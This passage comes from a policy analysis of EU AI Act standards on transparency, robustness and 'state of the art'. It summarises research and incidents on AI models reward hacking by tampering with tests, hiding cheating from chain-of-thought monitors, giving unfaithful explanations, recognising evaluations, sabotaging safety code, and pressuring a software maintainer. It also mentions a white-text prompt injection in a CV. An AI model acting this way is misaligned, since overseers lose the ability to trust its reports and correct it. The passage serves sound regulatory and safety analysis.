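Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested that hope in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it. Sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data both helped the successful teams, so the result is better evidence for giving auditors access than for any one technique.

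### Reading what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it easier to look for the causes of their behavior. A second model can read this reasoning and alert a person if it mentions cheating or deception. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks by tampering with the tests. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%.

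The method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model computes. In one of the circuit-tracing experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its computation. The model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. In TS 6254's terms, this explanation was a valid justification for the answer but a false rationale.

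Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how common such omissions are in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once with a hint about the answer, such as a remark attributed to a professor. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In other experiments, models learned to exploit scoring errors almost every time, but in most of the test environments they mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

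These figures may make monitoring look worse than it is, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) studied harder tasks and found that when models needed written steps to succeed, they could evade monitoring only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Monitoring is therefore more useful for an agent planning a long series of actions than for a credit-scoring model, which may need no written steps.

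When Baker and colleagues penalised a model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A standard that rewarded providers for harmless-looking reasoning could have the same effect, because it would give them a motive to train models to produce it. The written reasoning would then lose its value as evidence.

### A credit model with complete paperwork

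A simple formula shows what the definitions let through. A bank uses a neural network that reads an applicant's income, debts and bank transactions. Its behaviour is roughly

score = 40 + 10I − 5D − 15T

where I is monthly income and D is debt, both in thousands of euros. T is 1 if the account shows regular transfers abroad and 0 otherwise. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. In the real network, T would be an internal feature spread over many weights, and nobody at the bank or the developer knows that it exists.

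An applicant earns €3,000 a month, owes €2,000 and sends money to her parents in another country. She scores 40 + 30 − 10 − 15 = 45, and the bank refuses the loan. Its explanation tool reports that she would have qualified with €1,000 less debt, which is true because her score would then be 50. Debt did lower her score, so this explanation counts as a rationale under the TS 6254 draft, where a rationale needs to name only one cause. But someone with the same income and debts who sends no money abroad scores 60 and gets the loan.

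The developer's paperwork is otherwise excellent. The manual describes the purpose, the accuracy, the training data and the meaning of each score.

In the opposite case, another developer has traced every important feature in its model and removed the one for foreign transfers, but hasn't explained in the manual that a high score means a good borrower. A loan officer takes a high score to mean high risk and turns away the best applicants.

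| Meaning | Good manual, unknown internals | Known internals, bad manual |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Probably accepts | Rejects |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Accepts if the information counts as appropriate | Rejects, at least for loan officers |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | The developer can complete the list | Gaps under intended use and outputs |
| IEEE 7001, for users | Level 1, or 3 if the tool's explanations count | Probably level 0 |
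| TS 6254, explainability | Accepts if staff understand the reasons given | Accepts for engineers, not for loan officers |
| Research interpretability | Rejects | Accepts |

Some verdicts are less certain than the table suggests. Article 13 calls for performance figures for particular groups "when appropriate". If the developer compared applicants by nationality, it might find that the model refuses too many creditworthy migrants. The figures wouldn't show that transfers were the reason, but they would give the developer a reason to investigate. An ordinary test could also expose the problem by removing the transfers from a few hundred files and running the model again, but somebody would first have to suspect the transfers. IEEE 7001 requires honest information about causes, which might count against the explanation tool too, though the tool's statement about debt is accurate but incomplete.

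### Should standards require more than disclosure?

The best argument for disclosure is that people who use a system, like the second developer's loan officer, need to know what its output means and when not to trust it. A graph of internal features won't help them. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, therefore treat transparency as part of interface design. They recommend showing users the factors behind a decision and warning them when a recommendation is uncertain.

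Courts have similar needs. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. The explanation tool in the example does this for debt, but it would have to do the same for the transfers to describe what the bank actually applied.

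Engineers add that interpretability isn't ready for a standard. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write that for many AI systems, nobody can give a mechanistic explanation that counts as engineering proof of safety. They would rely on tests, statistics and assurance cases instead. Their view may carry weight in the committee, since the listed chair of CEN's transparency project, Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, is apparently the same Bisconti. Results from 2025 support their view. Two laboratories that each understood a quarter of their prompts could easily reach different verdicts on the same model.

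Critics reply that explanations produced without access to a model's computation can be misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this for two popular explanation tools. Both tools alter the input many times and measure how the output changes. The altered inputs often look unlike real people, for example because they combine an old applicant's savings with a teenager's employment history. The researchers built a model that discriminated against real applicants but applied a harmless rule to inputs it detected as altered, so the tools reported innocent reasons for its decisions. A provider doing this deliberately would violate Article 13's requirement of correct information, but an assessor who relied on the same tools might not notice.

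Credit-scoring developers can also avoid the dispute by using models people can read directly, as Cynthia Rudin argued they should in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to explain a black-box model of loan repayment. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and found it about as accurate as the black boxes. If a readable model would be about as accurate for a given product, the developer doesn't need an opaque one and can't use the immaturity of circuit tracing as an excuse.

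The argument from immaturity is much stronger for large language models, which have no readable substitute of similar ability. A single rule for all high-risk systems would therefore be either too weak for credit scores or impossible for language models to meet. Bisconti and Galisai propose a division that could help, in which general standards set out methods and kinds of evidence and sector standards set the thresholds. A credit standard could then require a readable model unless the provider shows that such a model performs substantially worse.

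### Where interpretability evidence could earn credit

Interpretability findings can already help with compliance, but no current text requires them. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explainability techniques to Article 13's general duty, to its items on explaining and interpreting outputs, and to the oversight measures that the instructions must describe. Under these provisions, a technique counts to the extent that it helps the deployer. A provider could use circuit tracing to find out why its model rejects certain applicants and include the result in the instructions. It would get the same credit for using a simpler tool that produced an equally usable explanation, even a false one, as long as nobody detected the error.

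Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, and it mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available". Again, the tools are for a person looking at a particular result. The technical documentation that a provider prepares for the authorities has more room for interpretability findings, because Annex IV of the Act requires it to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms. The documentation could list the important internal features, although a description of the network's type and training will probably satisfy most assessors. The provider could also cite interpretability findings in its risk management file as evidence that it had looked for a hazard and removed it.

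The content of TS 6254 leaves more room for interpretability research. Its methods include ablation (removing parts of a system to see what changes) and both local and global analysis of trained models. But it is guidance, and following it creates no presumption of conformity. The draft prEN 18229-2 could give such evidence more weight by requiring providers to say whether an explanation describes the actual causes of an output or only a sufficient reason for it. The TS 6254 draft already has a term for each. A developer that has never looked inside its model could comply honestly by labelling its explanation a "justification", so the requirement would be workable even if the committee heard the objection that causal methods are too immature to count as state of the art.

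## Robustness: stable performance, resistance to attack and pursuit of the right goal

Engineers call a model robust if it keeps working when conditions change. A provider can test for this even if it cannot explain the model. The AI Act requires every high-risk system to be robust and resistant to attack. Alignment researchers study both properties, and also whether a system that keeps working is still pursuing the goal its developers intended.

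### What Article 15 requires

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 4, on robustness, says a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its environment. Providers may use redundancy, such as a backup that takes over after a failure. If a system keeps learning in use, they must limit feedback loops. For example, a hiring model that retrains on the careers of people it selected gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done, so an early bias can reinforce itself.

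Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity. It protects the system against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance.

Which of the two paragraphs applies depends on whether an attacker caused the problem. If rain blurs a camera image and the system misreads a road sign, paragraph 4 applies, but if somebody puts stickers on the sign to cause the same error, paragraph 5 does. A model that has learned the wrong goal involves no attacker, so paragraph 5 doesn't apply. The wrong goal might count as an error within the system under paragraph 4, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

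Writers on the Act use "robustness" differently too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, discusses robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep operating as intended when people try to bypass its safeguards, and treats other kinds of robustness separately. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also includes robustness to extreme loads, changing data and failing components. One of its methods is chaos engineering, in which engineers break parts of a system on purpose to see whether the rest keeps working.

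The Act gives no number for an "appropriate level". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question for providers about what numerical threshold they think the phrase means. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that these will become de facto industry standards alongside the harmonised ones. A popular benchmark could therefore entrench a narrow meaning of robustness, even if no committee chose that meaning.

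### Performance "under any circumstances"

The international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No system meets this definition literally. A speech recogniser, for instance, will fail next to a running jet engine. An assessor has to choose which circumstances to consider and how much loss of performance to accept, and those choices determine what the word means in practice.

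The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks helps with the choices. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), surveys the available methods and sets no requirements. Part 2 covers mathematical proof. Part 3, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated as a draft in December 2025, covers statistical testing.

The draft of Part 3 starts from a system's domain, the range of inputs its designers meant it to handle. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise and rare loanwords test the system's robustness inside the domain, while Austrian German tests its robustness outside the domain.

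A change in the mix of users also counts as a robustness concern. Suppose the recogniser gets 95% of men's sentences right and 85% of women's. With equal numbers of men and women, it scores 90%. If women make up 80% of its users, it scores 87%, although the model has not changed.

In the draft's simplest test, a provider measures performance under normal conditions and again under the chosen ones. The system "shall be considered robust" in that respect if the drop is smaller than a threshold set in advance. With a threshold of five percentage points, the recogniser passes. It would also pass if it got half of all sentences wrong under every condition, because the test measures only the change in performance. The Act's separate accuracy requirement has to cover that failure.

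The provider must document the conditions and justify the threshold, but it chooses both. The choice of conditions matters because better performance under one type of change does not reliably transfer to others, as *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, reports. For example, a speech recogniser that copes with traffic noise may still fail with a new accent.

### A guarantee around one input

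Statistical tests take samples, so they can miss a rare failure, whereas formal methods can prove that a defined region contains none. ISO/IEC (2023) draws this distinction between demonstrating stable performance and proving it in the introduction to the published Part 2. A draft of the same part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2022), gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "car". A proof might establish that the network still gives that label when the photograph is rotated by any angle up to five degrees.

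This property is called local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, up to a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A linear classifier with two inputs makes the calculation easy. It computes the score w·x + b and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. With w = (3, −4), b = 1 and x = (2, 1),

score = 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 + 1 = 3

so the answer is "yes". The answer can change only if a change in the input lowers the score by 3. In ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the most damaging change points directly against w. It lowers the score by the length of w, √(3² + 4²) = 5, for each unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore 3/5 = 0.6, and the answer stays "yes" for every input closer than that. The nearest point where the score reaches zero is (1.64, 1.48).

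If an attacker can instead change every input a little, the relevant distance is the largest change to any one input. Lowering the first input by t and raising the second by t reduces the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the certified radius is 3/7, or about 0.43.

If a provider advertises this classifier as "robust up to 0.5", the claim is true for Euclidean distance but false for maximum-coordinate distance. Moving each input by 0.5, to (1.5, 1.5), gives a score of −0.5 and the answer "no".

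Proofs become much harder for large networks, and ISO/IEC's draft notes that a local guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs. The definition also doesn't require the classifier's answer to be correct. A classifier that outputs "no" for every applicant has an unlimited certified radius at every input. If the right answer for (2, 1) is "no", the certificate above guarantees only that the classifier makes the same mistake for all neighbouring inputs.

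### Attacks and small perturbations

Researchers became interested in tiny changes to inputs because of attacks on image classifiers. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that barely visible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it.

The European cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, keeps this idea. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Article 15(5) is broader because it covers any input designed to make the model err.

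Suppose a job applicant adds a paragraph of invisible white text to a CV, telling the screening model to rank it first. The applicant designed the input to cause a mistake, so it fits the Act's wording, but a paragraph is hardly a small perturbation. A better definition was available eight years before the draft, when Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small.

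The narrow wording may do little harm, because other parts of the draft cover what it omits. The draft defines hidden instructions of this kind as indirect prompt injection. It also defines "model evasion" broadly, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, and has a clause on red-team testing, where testers play the attacker. The problem is more likely to appear in the clause on adversarial testing. According to a note, adversarial attacks rely on adversarial examples, so a provider could argue that it only has to test small changes under that clause. Deleting the word "small" would prevent the dispute.

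The draft describes AI cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", a phrase from the Act's recitals. This description doesn't cover a model that goes wrong without an attacker. The closest entry that might is "model flaw", a weakness in a model's design or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise its security, reliability or intended behaviour. According to the notes, such flaws exist independently of attacks and can come from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", which could describe a wrong goal. But the definition itself requires exploitation and the document is about attacks, so a wrong goal probably counts as a model flaw only if an outsider can exploit it.

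### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Part of what researchers mean by robustness closely matches the standards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed robustness to distributional shift, where the data a system receives in use differs from its training data. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 covers the same problem.

Researchers later distinguished two ways a system can fail after such a shift. It may lose its skill, like the recogniser that can't follow Austrian speakers, or it may keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation.

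*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard demonstration, which uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the monsters skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training had rewarded getting the coin and going right equally, so the agents did not have to learn the difference. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often.

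The 2021 version of this paper used the term "objective robustness" for the missing property, so a committee that wanted its robustness standard to cover goals would have a precedent in the research.

More recent experiments found related failures in language models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A robustness test made up of noisy or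 reworded conversations could have missed the problem.

In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. This shows that a model can have the necessary skill and recognise the harm but still act badly. It isn't clear that this was goal misgeneralisation, because nobody has shown what goal the model had learned.

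An invented case shows how such a system could pass a test of stable performance. A benefits office trains an agent to collect missing documents and approve eligible applicants. In the training data, ineligible people had always given up before their files were complete, so the agent learns to complete files and approve them. Its provider accepts a drop of up to five percentage points in the share of correct decisions.

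| Condition | Files completed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 98% | 97% |
| Blurred scans | 96% | 95% |
| Misspelled letters | 97% | 96% |
| Small hostile changes to documents | 95% | 93% |
| Ineligible applicants who don't give up | 98% | 2% |

If the provider tests only blurred scans, misspellings and hostile changes, the largest drop is four points and the agent passes. Persistent ineligible applicants are the equivalent of the moved coin. With them, the agent completes files as well as ever, but nearly all its decisions are wrong.

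The definition in ISO/IEC's draft covers those applicants, since they differ from the training data. However, somebody at the provider has to suspect that completeness and eligibility might not always go together. A standards engineer could fairly call this an ordinary gap in the test data. For a system with one narrow task, a careful list of conditions may close the gap. Bisconti and Galisai would help providers draw up such a list by requiring them to analyse scenarios based on known kinds of failure, such as distribution shift and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. A list is much less reliable for a general-purpose agent, because its developers can't foresee most of the tasks people will give it.

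### Models that recognise tests

A test is good evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Until 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and used the full pollution controls only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial.

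Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. If one transcript of each kind were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, and the human comparison group would do so 92% of the time.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a different measure for a more capable model. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour as a result, or how often it suspects a test during ordinary work.

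An assessor would need both of those missing numbers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies 96% of the assessor's cases as possible tests, the assessor will observe misbehaviour in 0.04 × 5% = 0.2% of them. The model would pass a standard that allowed 1%. If it classifies only 20% of its real tasks as possible tests, it misbehaves in 0.8 × 5% = 4% of them, twenty times the measured rate. If that share is also 96% for real tasks, the measured rate is accurate, but only until the model learns to distinguish them from tests.

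AISI's replays of the July incident are hard to interpret for this reason. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Either better training or better test recognition could explain the lower attack rate.

Evidence from real use avoids part of the problem. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 requires providers to collect representative data regularly and check them against the original thresholds. For an agent, records of what it did in real use are better evidence than rerunning the same inputs in a laboratory. Someone still has to notice the misbehaviour in those records, and AISI warns that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening.

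Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes experiments in which misbehaviour increased in some cases after researchers suppressed internal features related to recognising tests. A provider with access to the model's internals could include such an experiment in its robustness evidence. Providers of simple scoring models don't need to, because a formula that turns income and debt into a number gives the same result whether an assessor or a bank supplies the figures.

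### Specific tests and shared definitions

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that a general standard cannot choose the right conditions for everyone. They divide any claim of robustness into what must stay stable and under what kinds of change. Both depend on the use, the data and the model. The measure of performance also varies. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it blocks some good ones, whereas a shop may accept false alarms if it catches most thieves.

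Their main comparison is between two systems that use similar neural networks to find disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, against six kinds of adversarial attack. They trained the other, which detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Passing the tuberculosis test would be little evidence that a system could withstand hostile changes to a tissue image.

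Tamponi and colleagues would keep the general standards for principles and terminology and add domain-specific ones, each with a catalogue of changes to test. They also propose a public repository where providers could suggest new methods. They point out that the Commission's request already calls for a range of technical options.

Their diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy would need a lot of work from committees that have already missed their deadlines. The repository would be faster to update, although new methods in it would carry no presumption of conformity.

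Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) argue for shared definitions in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They derived 43 requirements for audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. One requirement is a common vocabulary, because words such as "robustness" and "failure" can mean different things in engineering, legal and organisational work, so an auditor and a developer may read the same claim differently. Across all the requirements, practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in about 81% of their ratings. This is modest evidence, since only about 8% of the people invited responded and few auditors would object to clear terms.

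The two proposals are compatible. Owotogbe and colleagues also want definitions and thresholds suited to each domain, and their form for a robustness claim can include both. It covers the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the criterion for passing. A claim for the benefits office might read: "The agent approves fewer than 1% of ineligible applicants, including those who submit complete files."

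A general standard could prescribe this form and leave the thresholds to each sector. The provider has to name the intended behaviour, so the form can cover goals without the committee having to agree on what a model's goal is. Another of the 43 requirements, that auditors identify causes of failure such as shortcut learning, would support this use. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that merely accompanied the right answer in training, such as completeness in the case of the benefits agent.

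### Where the robustness requirements now sit

StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, shows that the Commission's request treats accuracy and robustness as separate items. But in May 2025, CEN planned to cover them together in Part 2 of its trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229-2. The comment period for the combined part closed on 6 January 2026, according to its entry in the Serbian register. Part 2 then became the part on transparency.

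On 4 August 2026, Germany's standards body opened projects for two new parts of CEN's EN 18229, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. The page for Part 5 lists a planned document number, DIN EN 18229-5, but no draft. AESIA's guide to robustness still lists prEN 18229-2 as the relevant standard under development, so providers can easily look in the wrong place.

The cybersecurity draft is much further along. CEN submitted prEN 18282 to enquiry on 7 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 12 January 2027. If the Commission cites it before Part 5, providers will have a presumption of conformity for resisting attackers but not for coping with changed conditions, and they could shift their testing budgets towards attacks. Manufacturers of regulated products who want to avoid an external assessment would still have to wait for Part 5 or for a substitute from the Commission.

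The delay leaves the committee free to choose its definition. The wording in ISO/IEC 22989 is an obvious candidate, broad enough to cover cases where a system pursues the wrong goal in new circumstances. Lock-in is more likely to come from the accompanying tests than from the definition. If Part 5 requires tests only for noise, faults and gradual changes in data, adding a test for goals later will be harder than including one now. The committee could base such a test on CoinRun by requiring providers to find something that always accompanied success in training, separate it from the intended result, and check which of the two the system pursues.

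## The draft definition of state of the art and which techniques count

A provider could run a test like CoinRun on its product today, but whether the result helps with compliance depends partly on what "state of the art" means. In machine learning research, a method is state of the art if it has the best result so far on some benchmark, and it may lose that position within weeks. In the AI Act, the phrase refers to what experts generally accept, so a method with the best benchmark result can still be too new to qualify.

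Article 8 of the Act requires high-risk systems to meet the technical requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the Act doesn't specify which methods this includes and leaves that to standards. For risk management, the standard is prEN 18228, which CEN submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026 and plans to publish on 30 March 2027.

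The draft's Slovenian edition of July 2026, which contains the English text, defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience (definition 3.2.7). According to a note, this means what people currently and generally accept as good practice. It need not include the latest research if that research is still experimental or technologically immature.

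### Where the note came from

The definition is at least thirty years old. The committee took it from Guide 2, a general vocabulary for standards work, whose 2004 edition left this part of the 1996 text unchanged (ISO/IEC, 2004). CEN and CENELEC adopted the 2004 edition as the European standard EN 45020 in 2006, replacing a 1998 version, according to the Slovenian edition (SIST, 2007).

The draft's source line cites Guide 2 and attributes the note to the committee, but the note has precedents in the medical device field. EU directives on medical devices already referred to the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, did not define the phrase until its third edition (ISO, 2019). Johner Institute's *State of the art* quotes the note that accompanies that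 definition.

| Text | What it adds to the Guide 2 definition |
|---|---|
| ISO 14971, 2019 | Accepted good practice in technology and medicine; not necessarily the most advanced solution |
| Commission's request, June 2025 | Accepted good practice in technology; not necessarily research that is still experimental or immature |
| prEN 18228, May 2026 | The same two points as the request, in a note |

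The committee therefore had little choice, because the European Commission had specified how to understand "state of the art" and could refuse to cite a standard that ignored the instruction.

In one respect, the AI wording is more open to new techniques than the medical version. Under ISO 14971, the state of the art need not include the most advanced solution, even if that solution works well. The AI note excludes only experimental or immature research, so a provider can't use it to dismiss a new method that has already been shown to work. The provider could still argue that the method isn't generally accepted.

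### What counts as harm and as acceptable risk

A technique helps a provider comply if it lowers a risk or provides evidence that the risk is low, so the draft's definitions of harm and risk also affect which techniques count.

The committee adapted its definition of harm from Guide 51, which covers safety in standards. It deleted damage to property and the environment and added interference with fundamental rights. Interference counts as harm even if it causes no further damage. In the draft's example, accessing a person's private information without consent is enough. Under this definition, a system that ranks a woman lower because of her sex harms her even if she never finds out.

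The draft keeps older wording in its definition of "serious incident", which still includes serious harm to property even though the definition of harm now mostly excludes it. If an AI agent deleted a company's product catalogue against instructions, alignment researchers would call this a failure, but the provider could argue that no harm occurred under the draft's definition. The argument would be weaker if the catalogue belonged to a sole trader, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people's property.

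The draft keeps the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. According to a note, the probability takes into account the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, so oversight can lower it. If a hiring system wrongly rejects 2% of a group of applicants and recruiters correct 60% of those errors in time, the probability of harm is 2% × 40% = 0.8%.

This works for errors that a provider can count, but nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a capable agent will deceive its overseers. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer who cannot estimate a probability must list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate the risk. The AI standard needs the same rule, because providers could otherwise record an unknown probability as a low one.

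The provider compares each risk with a limit it has set itself. The draft requires objective criteria but doesn't set acceptable levels of risk. The provider isn't entirely free, since the draft defines acceptable risk by society's current values and describes consultation as useful when setting criteria. Gornet argues in a doctoral thesis that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard value judgements, which leaves them too imprecise to turn principles into compliance measures.

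Gornet and Maxwell note that providers must reduce the residual risk, the risk left after all measures, to a "reasonable" level that depends on the state of the art. If the best accepted practice leaves eight wrong rejections per thousand applicants, a provider can defend a limit of eight even if an experimental method would leave four.

### The preferred order of risk controls

According to VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), providers following the draft should first make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and rely on information and training for users only as a last resort. Machinery engineers have long used this order, preferring to remove a dangerous blade rather than fit a guard, and to fit a guard rather than rely on a warning label.

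The draft's ranking adds little to Article 9 of the Act, which already lists much the same three kinds of measure and reserves the second for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. VDE, however, thinks Article 9 sets no priorities and regards the ranking as an addition.

Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". An experimental method can be feasible long before it is generally accepted. Read strictly, the Act could therefore require more of providers than the draft's note suggests, although Article 8 weakens that argument by referring to the acknowledged state of the art.

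### Three techniques in a hiring system

Imagine hiring software that wrongly rejects 20 of every 1,000 qualified applicants over 55 because of their age. Its provider has set a limit of five and considers three techniques:

- **Human review:** a recruiter rereads every rejected application from this age group.
- **A test of internal features:** the developers look inside the model for a pattern that responds to signs of age, such as graduation dates. They remove it and repeat the original test.
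- **An AI checker:** a second AI system resubmits each rejected application with the signs of age altered. If the result changes, a recruiter decides.

The numbers below are invented, and the last column is an inference from the text.

| Technique | Wrong rejections left per 1,000 | What the text supports | Likely credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 8 | Accepted practice | Credited, though weakly if it is only an instruction |
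| Internal-feature test | 4 | Evidence obtained by "other means" | Credited for measured results; otherwise permitted without credit |
| AI checker | 3 | A protective measure; "alternative calculations" as verification | Credited if the provider measures how well it works |

Human review has the strongest claim to count as state of the art. Nobody would call it experimental, and the draft's normative references include a part of CEN's trustworthiness framework whose title mentions human oversight. That reference is out of date, because the part now covers only logging, but the committee can easily correct it. The ranking of controls limits how much credit human review gets. It counts as a protective measure if the software holds each rejection until a recruiter has reread it, but only as information for users if the manual merely asks recruiters to do so.

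Human review isn't enough to meet a limit of five, but the provider could raise the limit to ten and would then need neither of the newer techniques. An assessor could challenge the higher limit, and an employer might still be liable for each case of discrimination, but the draft contains no number that rules out a limit of ten. The provider's freedom to set the limit therefore matters more here than the definition of the state of the art.

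The internal-feature test counts mainly because of its results. Removing the pattern is a design change, the most preferred kind of control, and wrong rejections fell from 20 to four when the test was repeated. The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something, from "observation, measurement, test or by other means". The before-and-after comparison clearly qualifies, so the provider doesn't have to persuade anyone that interpretability works.

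The provider would have to do so if it made a broader claim, for example that the model no longer represents age and so cannot discriminate by age even in untested situations. Only the internal analysis supports this claim. The provider may put the analysis in its file, but an assessor could point to the note about experimental research and give the analysis no weight.

The AI checker falls between the other two. Its parts are familiar, and the provider can measure how many wrong rejections it catches. But an assessor may worry that the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, or that the method isn't generally accepted. The definition doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. AI companies already use models to monitor other models, but a seller of hiring software may never have tried it.

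The draft does not discourage any of these techniques, but a provider may still avoid the newer two because it would have to explain them to an assessor who is already familiar with human review.

### Complying without the standard

A provider that expects such a dispute may show directly that its system meets Article 9 instead of following prEN 18228. The recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* calls harmonised standards "a means" of demonstrating conformity, which allows for other means. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the planned standards as an accessible option for demonstrating compliance.

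A provider that takes the direct route avoids the draft's note explaining "state of the art" but not the phrase itself, which also appears in Article 8 of the Act. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, also reads the Act itself as requiring measures that reflect the state of the art. But the Act doesn't define the phrase, so the provider can argue for a more generous meaning.

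Under other EU product laws, a manufacturer that takes this route often loses the right to assess its own product. A toymaker that applies the harmonised standards in full can do the assessment itself. Otherwise it must submit the toy to a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. EU law has similar rules for some dangerous machines, such as certain circular saws, and for internet-connected radio equipment. The AI Act has such a rule for biometric systems but not for hiring software.

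For radio equipment, one design choice can determine whether a manufacturer needs a notified body. In January 2025, the Commission cited a series of cybersecurity standards for connected devices, but withheld the presumption of conformity from products that let users go without a password, so manufacturers that wanted to keep that option needed a notified body.

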